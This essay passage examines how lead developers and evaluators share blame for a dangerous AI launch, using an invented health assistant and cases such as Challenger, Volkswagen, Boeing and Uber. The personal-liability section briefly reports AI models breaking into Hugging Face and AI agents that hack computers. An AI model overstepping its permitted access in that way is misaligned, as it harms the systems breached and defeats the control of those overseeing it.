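The lead has authority over the design and the recommendation to release, and sees more of the evidence than anyone else on the team or among the executives. The lead's reactions also teach the team what they can safely say. These powers support four duties:

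1. Seek out bad news.
2. Answer objections with reasons.
3. Pass serious objections upward unfiltered.
4. Stop a dangerous release, or escalate the matter to someone who can.

Leads have to look for bad news because people who fear a hostile reaction seldom volunteer it. A lead can read a sample of raw transcripts every week, or ask each tester what result would make them delay the launch.

When a lead developer gives reasons for a decision, an objector can check them. If the health assistant's lead says only "We've added a warning", the evaluator can only accept or resent the decision. The evaluator could ask for evidence and propose a test if the lead also said that the warning should stop nine in ten users from taking a wrong dose.

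No board will read 200 transcripts, so a lead can summarise the routine results. The lead can still meet the duty to pass objections upward unfiltered by attaching the three dangerous answers and the evaluator's objection in the evaluator's own words. An executive might object that companies pay leads to filter information, but a lead who wants to launch on time is badly placed to paraphrase the case for delay.

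The duty to stop or escalate depends on how serious the danger is, because executives would soon ignore a lead who took every disagreement to the board. A lead may also delegate much of the work. Someone in charge of 40 engineers cannot read every test result, but can make sure a competent person does.

### Three versions of the launch

In the invented case, the lead developer read the evaluator's results and shipped the health assistant with a warning. Which duties are at issue depends on what the lead knew and decided.

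Suppose the evaluator saved the results in a shared folder, and the lead recommended release without opening it. The lead couldn't answer or forward an objection they had never heard, so their failure was not checking the results. Anyone about to release a product that gives medical doses should ask what the safety test found. The judgment would be different if the lead had asked and a colleague had wrongly said that the test found no problems.

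Suppose the lead saw the three failures and honestly thought the warning would be enough. Competent people misjudge risks, so the mistake is a breach of duty only if the lead didn't check that belief with the care the danger called for. In nine days the team could have shown the three answers, with the warning attached, to 50 volunteers and asked what dose each would take. If the lead also sent the executives only a reassuring summary, that was a worse failure than the misjudgment, because it removed the best chance of someone else catching the mistake.

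In the last version, the lead recommended a delay and attached the full results, but the executives launched anyway. This lead looked for bad news and passed it on, but can still write to the board and refuse to sign any statement that the product is ready. A lead who stays in the job also keeps some authority over the design, and can press for the assistant to decline questions about children's doses or for a pharmacist to check real conversations from the first day.

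### Culpable ignorance

The lead who never opened the folder can truthfully claim ignorance, but most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a harm. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know of the danger but would have learned of it from the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith called the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant when the knowledge matters. The doctor's ignorance is culpable if the doctor is to blame for not reading the journal.

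Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that this reasoning lets far more people off than it first appears to. The argument, which Michael Zimmerman had put forward in 1997, runs roughly as follows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018):

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from a benighting act that they knew was wrong at the time.
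3. If they did not know that, the search has to move back to a still earlier benighting act.
4. Blame must therefore begin with someone doing what they consciously believed, all things considered, to be wrong.

Suppose the lead did not open the folder because they assumed the evaluator would phone about anything serious. On Rosen's view, the lead is to blame only if that assumption resulted from an earlier occasion when they knowingly took less care than they should have. Such occasions may be rare and are very hard to identify, so we could seldom be confident that an ignorant wrongdoer deserved blame.

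Alexander Guerrero replies that people who are unsure whether an act is wrong can deserve blame for taking the risk of doing it. William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that people are to blame for their ignorance if it results from vices such as overconfidence or incuriosity and they had the ability and opportunity to do better. Neil Levy objects that arrogant people who do not see their arrogance as a fault have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct it, so it is unreasonable to expect them to.

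Levy's objection is weaker against a lead developer than against most people. Anyone who accepts the job of recommending releases knows that tests sometimes find dangers, and that not having seen a result is different from having seen a good one. This gives an arrogant lead as much reason to ask about the result as a modest one. By recommending release without knowing what the test found, the lead takes the kind of risk Guerrero describes. Rosen's argument is more plausible for a junior engineer who had not been told that the folder mattered.

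A lead can also choose to stay ignorant. One who tells the team to "bring me solutions, not problems" becomes less likely to hear about problems, and this may affect every later launch. American courts sometimes treat such people as if they had known. In 2011 the Supreme Court described "willful blindness" as when someone believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

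### Moral luck

Suppose two companies launch identical health assistants on the same day. Both leads saw three failures in 200 test conversations, added the same warning and recommended release for the same reasons. In the first week each assistant gives 15 dangerous answers, about as many as expected from 1,000 conversations at the test's failure rate. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of injuring someone, the chance that a given assistant injures no one that week is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. There is about a 50% chance that exactly one of the two assistants injures someone, in which case its lead may face a lawsuit while the other lead gets a bonus.

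Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called such cases "moral luck" in two papers in 1976. Nagel compared drivers who are equally careless, only one of whom hits a child in the road. We blame that driver more, even though neither driver controlled where the child was. This conflicts with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Nagel saw the same problem in the situations people face. For example, a lead developer whose evaluator happens to find no failures never has to choose between safety and a deadline.

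Zimmerman denies that a decision's consequences add to a person's blame for making it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. On this view, the two leads are equally to blame. Someone who disagrees can say that we judge people for what they have done as well as what they decided, and only one of the leads has helped injure somebody.

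In Williams's example, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own will feel a regret that no bystander could, and we would think less of a driver who felt none. Similarly, the unlucky lead owes the injured user an explanation and help, which the lucky lead owes to nobody. But an inquiry into how well each lead did the job should reach the same verdict on both.

A company that investigates only the launches that hurt someone will miss leads whose poor decisions happened to cause no harm. Their methods will look sound, and colleagues may copy them. The company could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of its successful launches and judging each lead only on what they knew, or should have found out, before release.

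### Four failures and who paid for them

Courts and regulators have rarely dealt with the lead developer of an AI system, but four older cases show whom they pursue when technology fails.

No individual answered publicly for the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine. The one person who wrote its software left the manufacturer in 1986. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, lawyers in one of the lawsuits could not get information about the programmer from the company, and the case settled before they could question him. Nancy Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the accidents.

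In the Therac-25 accidents, other people's decisions mattered at least as much as the programmer's. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, point out that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors. Its mechanical safety locks, which the Therac-25 lacked, limited the consequences.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to pollute far more on the road. The company assigned one of them, James Liang, to make the software recognise the American tests. He also attended meetings at which colleagues lied to regulators. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. The judge also fined him $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had requested, DW reported.

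People above Liang also faced trial, but much later. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that the former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, while the highest-ranking defendant received probation. The longest sentence went to the person whose job most resembled a lead developer's. The convictions are under appeal, and the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies responsibility, is on hold because of his health, according to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

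Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million. The court found that he had stopped sales of the cars far too late, though he had not started the cheating, according to wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig*. A lead developer has a similar duty to stop a dangerous release.

Mark Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the plane's nose down. Forkner was the chief technical pilot and had not designed MCAS. He told the regulator how the new plane differed from the old one, so that the regulator could decide what training pilots needed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleged that he had learned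 of an important change to MCAS and hidden it.

The case depended on what Forkner knew, and nobody had to explain to the jury how the design flaws had got through. A senior engineer testified that he had told Forkner about the change by phone, but there was no record of the call, and Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that omitted the change. The jury acquitted Forkner in less than two hours, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*.

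In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

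The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that five days before the crash Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, warned the division's top executives that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers poorly trained. His email said that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Fortune (2018). The executives had time to suspend the tests before the crash, though not to retrain the drivers.

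### The moral crumple zone

Elish borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects a technology's reputation at the expense of its human operator. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

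Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when the press and the public look for someone who could have intervened. She treats the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Its operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

Vasquez fits the idea best. She was the only person convicted, although other people had more control over the braking system, the training and the decision to test on public roads. She was still partly at fault, because watching the road was her job. Forkner fits the idea in part. The press vilified him over his crude private messages, but designing the software was not part of his job. Liang does not fit it, because he knew what the software was for and helped to make it work, though others had more power to end the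 fraud.

The four famous cases suggest why blame can miss the people with the most control, though they can't show how often it does. A criminal court needs proof of what a particular person did or knew. A video of a driver looking down can supply that proof, but responsibility for a weak safety programme may be spread over years of budgets and meetings.

A lead developer usually has far more control than Vasquez did, so it is usually fair to blame one for a reckless launch. It is unfair if the company gave the lead the title without the time to test or the power to delay. Investigators can check by asking what would have happened if the lead had refused to recommend release. If the executives would have asked a deputy to sign instead, they deserve much of the blame.

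### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members must report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and they may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act. The code also requires "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently during use or not deploy the system. Under that rule, the health assistant's lead could not justify launching it without continuing to check real conversations.

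The code of ethics of the IEEE, the main international society for electrical and electronic engineers, requires members to put public safety first and promptly disclose dangers. They must also seek and accept honest criticism of their technical work, which is close to a duty to look for problems in it.

Neither society can stop anyone from building AI. At most, they can expel a member, which means little to a developer who never joined. A doctor who ignores evidence that a treatment is dangerous can lose the right to practise, but software developers generally need no licence. Leveson and Turner predicted in 1993 that more accidents like those of the Therac-25 would make certification inevitable. American licensing boards introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

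The codes may have little influence even on people who read them. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants who were shown the ACM code made much the same choices as those who were not. A code may still help someone who already has a doubt, because an evaluator can quote it to show that an objection is part of the job.

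### Personal liability

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Firms must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

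One of these fines closely matches the case of the unopened folder. In 2018 the bank TSB moved millions of customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them adequately. Regulators also fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

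A similar regime for AI would suit lead developers with real authority. They would know their duties in advance, and a lead who lacked the power to delay a launch would have a strong reason to demand it before taking the job. But such fines have been rare, and a wealthy executive could easily pay a fine like Abarca's. Managers might also respond by collecting signatures and reassurances instead of looking for faults.

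American food and drug law is stricter. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. Under this law, managers with the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty of a crime even if they did not intend it or take part in it. They can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. The same law covers medical devices, so managers at the health assistant's company could be criminally liable if the product counted as one.

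Several members of Congress called for tougher liability in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Representative Ro Khanna demanded "mandatory liability and criminal penalties", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The Frontier Act, a House bill, would allow civil or criminal penalties against companies that don't comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

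In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on AI agents that hack computers. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what an agent could do and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Murphy said heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

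The phrase "had reason to know" would make it harder for a lead to escape liability by avoiding test results. But the bill deals with hacking, so it would not help someone injured by a wrong dose. Criminal liability could also discourage the testing it depends on. An evaluator who recorded that a model could break into a hospital's network would create evidence against colleagues, and a nervous lead might not commission the test. Legislators could reduce that risk by treating prompt testing and disclosure as a defence.

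### Blameless review

Companies hold blameless reviews so that staff will keep reporting what went wrong. After an incident, the people involved describe what they saw and did, and the company promises not to punish them for mistakes they report honestly. Reviewers try to understand why each decision seemed sensible at the time. Google and the online marketplace Etsy have used this method.

Aviation has long used a similar approach. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made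 reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment cannot explain the whole increase, and a rise in reports does not prove that flying became safer.

Reviewers who look beyond the culprit can also find more of the causes. Leveson and Turner complained that most accounts of the Therac-25 accidents gave a software error as the only cause. Correcting each error as it was found had not made the machine safe. If the health assistant's company only fired its lead developer, the next lead would have the same deadline and the same untested warning.

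The objection to blameless review is that it can protect people who do not deserve it. A lead who had hidden the evaluator's report from the executives could admit it in the review and keep the job. Injured users would have reason to feel cheated. Evaluators would learn that managers can suppress their work without consequence, which would discourage reports just as punishment does.

A company can avoid both problems by protecting people who make honest mistakes and disciplining those who conceal evidence or punish others for raising it. Safety specialists call this approach a "just culture". A lead who misjudged the warning should be safe from punishment if they gave the executives the full objection, but not if they withheld it. The lead who never opened the folder is a harder case. Removing their authority to recommend releases would protect the public, and heavier discipline would make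 sense if they had ignored earlier reminders to check.

Someone other than the lead's manager should decide which side of the line a case falls on, because the manager may also have wanted the launch. The company also cannot promise immunity in court. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but no similar rule generally protects an AI company's internal review. Engineers writing such a review may therefore have to consider how a jury would interpret it.

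## Whether having objected lessens blame

The health assistant's evaluator objected, lost the argument and kept the job while the company launched the product. If investigators later ask who was to blame for the injuries, the evaluator will probably point to the objection. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a good case for judging how much an objection should count, because the engineers and managers involved testified under oath about what they had said the night before.

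### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineer Roger Boisjoly found that soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. In a July memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he warned Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, of a possible catastrophe. In August his colleague Arnold Thompson recommended that flights stop until the seals were tighter, but got no formal reply. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had come to treat the flaw as an acceptable risk, which is an example of the normalisation of deviance.

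On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. In a telephone call that evening, Boisjoly and Thompson warned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, that cold makes the rubber seals stiffer and slower to fill a gap. The seals had been at 53°F (12°C) in the coldest launch so far, and Lund recommended not launching below that temperature.

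George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had no data to quantify the danger.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch. Their one new argument was that the rings could lose three times as much material as they had in January 1985 and still seal. This did not address Boisjoly's main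 concern, that a cold ring might move too slowly to seal in time.

Lund told the commission that soot had leaked on both warm and cold flights, so he could not show that temperature was the cause. He also said that contractors normally had to prove a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening his team had ended up trying to prove it would fail. When a commissioner asked why he had not held to his decision, he said that in hindsight he probably should have.

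Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had expected to sign the new recommendation. He refused, so his supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah. McDonald then gave two Marshall managers three reasons to cancel: the cold seals, ice on the launch pad, and heavy seas that would keep ships from recovering the boosters. He added that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The managers promised to pass on his concerns, but they told Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the seas and the ice and not about the argument over the seals.

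Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

### Two accounts of complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit or decide on. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. Every member of a large organisation may be able to deny meeting either condition, so these assumptions seem to rule out complicity in large groups.

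The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects these assumptions in a book published in 2000. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable for the destruction, because each intended to do his part in what the group did together. He calls this a participatory intention.

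A participatory intention does not require enthusiasm. In his dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), Kutz criticised earlier theories for assuming that members of a group are wholeheartedly committed to its goal. An engineer can think a launch reckless, hope for a delay and still intend to finish the software on time.

The main difficulty is deciding what the joint project is. If it is "launching the health assistant", an accountant who pays the team's invoices may be taking part, but if it is "giving patients dangerous doses", nobody intends to take part. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests that a person can also be complicit because their professional role depends on the organisation's principles. This might explain why an evaluator, whose job exists because the company claims to test its products, is more closely involved than the accountant.

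Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who contributes nothing is not complicit, even if they deliberately looked away. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains the formula that the two used in a 2013 book to grade the blame of people who do contribute:

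CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is the person's blame for complicity.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on how voluntarily the person acted and whether they knew that they were contributing and that the act was wrong.
- BF is how bad the main wrong was.
- CF is the person's contribution, including how essential it was, how close to the harm and how easy to reverse.
- SP is how far the person shared the wrongdoers' purpose.

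A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has an RF of zero, so bears no blame. A person can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoers' purpose. The formula works better as a checklist than as a measurement. For instance, its second part leaves out how bad the wrong was, so sharing a thief's purpose could add as much blame as sharing a murderer's.

Neither theory treats objecting as an excuse by itself. For Kutz, objectors remain accountable if they keep doing their part. For Lepora and Goodin, an objection matters only if it changes one of the factors in their account or is evidence about one.

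### The evaluator, a silent engineer and the lead

Suppose the evaluator spends the last days before the launch checking that the warning appears on every screen. An engineer privately agrees that the doses are too dangerous, tells nobody, and finishes the software that looks up those doses. Suppose also that the decision to launch was wrong, since nobody can be complicit in a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

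Under Kutz's theory, the evaluator, the engineer and the lead developer are all accountable if each intended to do their part in the launch. The evaluator is accountable even if someone else would have checked the warning. But Kutz allows the appropriate response to vary with the accountable person's attitude and with who is responding. An injured user could fairly ask the evaluator for an explanation and still be much angrier with the lead.

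On Lepora and Goodin's account, the lead is a co-principal because the lead and the executives planned and carried out the launch together. The formula applies to the evaluator and the engineer. They can each be given an RF of 0.9, because neither was coerced and both knew about the doses, and an SP of zero, because both wanted a delay. If BF is 0.8 and their contributions are 0.1 for the evaluator and 0.4 for the engineer, their scores are about 0.07 and 0.29.

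These figures are invented, but they show that the engineer's higher score comes from doing more to make the launch possible. If the engineer had objected and then done the same work, the score would still be 0.29, unless staying silent had also contributed to the launch. Silence could have contributed if the lead told the executives that only one person was worried, because it would have helped make the objection look eccentric.

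Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, faced a similar choice. He agreed with the original recommendation against launching but could remember making only one brief comment during the private discussion. He thought Boisjoly and Thompson were already making the case as well as anyone could. He also remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if the managers asked him, which they did not.

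Russell may have had no better argument to offer, but the number of objectors was also evidence. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. His testimony is only moderate evidence that another objection would have helped, because he gave it after the accident and had known beforehand that some people at Thiokol were worried.

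### Does objecting end responsibility?

Boisjoly told the commission that he had given his view and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. Companies could not function if everyone who lost an argument refused to accept the result. It also seems unfair to blame people for a decision they tried to prevent. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, a committee member who votes against a release has no responsibility for the result of the vote.

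But a committee member who votes against a release and then helps build the product has still contributed to the launch. *Rogue Opposition* discusses an argument by the philosopher Juha Räikkä that people cannot always dissociate themselves from their group's guilt. The argument might apply to rich countries' overconsumption of poorer countries' resources. Someone who condemns this but consumes as much as before is still contributing to it.

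An objection can therefore free people from blame for a decision if they did what anyone could reasonably expect of them to prevent it, but it does not excuse what they do next. Boisjoly had no part in writing the final recommendation, and the boosters were already on the launch pad, so he had little left to contribute. The health assistant's evaluator did further work on the product and needs a separate justification for it, such as that a visible warning might protect some users.

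### Where and how people object

An engineer who complains about the doses only to friends at lunch has given nobody with authority a reason to delay the launch. An objection therefore plausibly lessens blame only if the person makes it where it could affect the decision.

An objection also has to be clear to lessen blame. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter Challenger, feared that ice from the launch pad might damage it. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe. At a meeting on the morning of the launch, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as caution rather than opposition, and the commission that investigated the accident agreed that the advice was ambiguous. Ice did not cause the accident, but if it had, Rockwell could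 hardly have claimed that it had plainly opposed the launch.

McDonald was misunderstood too. During the teleconference he said that cold would affect the second ring less than the first. He meant this as one point to consider, but Hardy took it as support for launching, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused.

However, judging objections by whether they worked would make blame depend on luck and other people's conduct. The Marshall managers' failure to pass on McDonald's warning about the seals did not make him more to blame. A fairer test is whether the objection had a reasonable chance of reaching someone able to act, given what the objector knew. By that test, the evaluator did well to object nine days before the launch, but should also have written to the executives if there was reason to think they had seen only a summary.

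When the teleconference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke, not even Boisjoly. Hardy had already said he would not launch over Thiokol's objections, so an objection from Boisjoly might have changed the outcome. But Boisjoly had argued for hours, and speaking then would have meant contradicting his employer in front of a major customer. He deserves much less blame for his silence than the managers who knew the engineers were still opposed and did not tell NASA.

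### Carrying on with full knowledge

People who object and then continue can seem more blameworthy than colleagues who never objected, because they can't plead ignorance. Suppose an engineer warns in writing that a product's doses could kill people, believes it would be wrong to help launch it, and finishes its software the next day anyway. Gideon Rosen argues that many people who do wrong out of ignorance are not blameworthy, but even his argument would not excuse this engineer.

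An engineer who objects but still does the work is guilty because they knew of the danger and went ahead, and the objection is only evidence that they knew. A silent colleague who knew as much and did the same work is at least as guilty, and gave nobody a chance to reconsider. Among people who did the same work, only someone blamelessly unaware of the danger is less guilty than the objector. If investigators treated an objection as increasing guilt, staff would learn to avoid writing down their doubts or looking at test results.

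Many objectors also believe they are right to stay. They may think the executives had the authority to decide, or that a replacement would be less careful. Lepora and Goodin consider a similar choice in humanitarian work, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord in order to feed starving people. They think this can be the lesser evil, but that the agency should still admit to contributing to a wrong. In the same way, it would be more honest for the evaluator to say, "I helped with a dangerous launch because I could make it a little safer," than to deny any part in it.

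### Objections for the record

Some people object mainly so that nobody can blame them later. They may object after the decision has been made, write to someone who can't change it, or keep the objection vague. "I have some concerns about dosage" would make the writer look prudent if the assistant hurt someone, but it would give an executive nothing to act on. If everyone at a company writes such messages, managers may stop noticing the serious ones.

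Filing an objection may also make someone feel they have done enough. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just rejected sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Later research suggests this effect is weak, and nobody has shown that it applies to engineers who object to a launch.

A self-protective objection can still be useful. McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry was partly about his own position, but he made it before the launch to managers who could have acted on it. The 1985 memos did not stop the flights, but they helped the commission establish what managers had known. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

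*Disclaiming Responsibility, Voicing Disagreements, and Negotiating Boundaries* (Bagnoli, 2021) argues that people who disclaim responsibility are challenging the way others assign it. A dated objection can support such a challenge, which matters most to junior staff who might otherwise take the blame for their managers' decisions. The evaluator does not have to choose between self-protection and protecting patients, because an email to the executives would record the objection just as well as a private note and might also delay the launch.

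### What objectors still owe after losing

How much more objectors are obliged to do depends partly on whether they had a fair hearing. A hearing is fair if the people deciding see the full evidence, are willing to change their minds and give reasons for their decision. Judges who dissent from a ruling often apply it in later cases because they accept the court's authority. Suppose the executives read the three dangerous answers, questioned the evaluator and a pharmacist, and concluded that the warning would protect users well enough. The evaluator would then have less reason to refuse further work, since the executives might be right and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

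But the patients had no part in that hearing. It can settle who decides for the company, but not whether the company may impose the risk on patients. The clearer and more serious the danger, the less a fair hearing can justify helping. If the executives accepted that the assistant would probably kill children and launched it to meet a sales target, then even if they had listened patiently to the evaluator, the evaluator should not help them.

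Thiokol's engineers had a long hearing, but it was not fair, because they had to show that the seals would fail and the managers left them out of the final decision. Hardy said that nobody on the teleconference was prevented from making a point, and Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final review as calm and rational. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

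Even after a fair hearing, objectors should not put their names to statements they believe are false. McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch, but it kept him from endorsing a recommendation he disagreed with. The evaluator can check that the warning appears on every screen without certifying that the assistant is safe. If the company uses the evaluator's tests to mislead patients, the evaluator would have to reveal the truth under Michael Davis's theory.

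Objectors should also check that their concerns have reached the people making the decision. McDonald reasonably assumed that Aldrich would hear about the seals, but asking him directly would have revealed that Aldrich hadn't. The lead developer still has a duty to pass on the evaluator's objection, but the evaluator can send an executive a two-line email asking whether they have heard it.

An evaluator who objected before the launch has a duty to speak up again when the evidence changes. If a user reports another dangerous dose in the first week, the evaluator should ask the executives to reconsider, because they approved the launch assuming the warning would work. An evaluator who ignored that report would share the blame for later injuries, despite the earlier objection.
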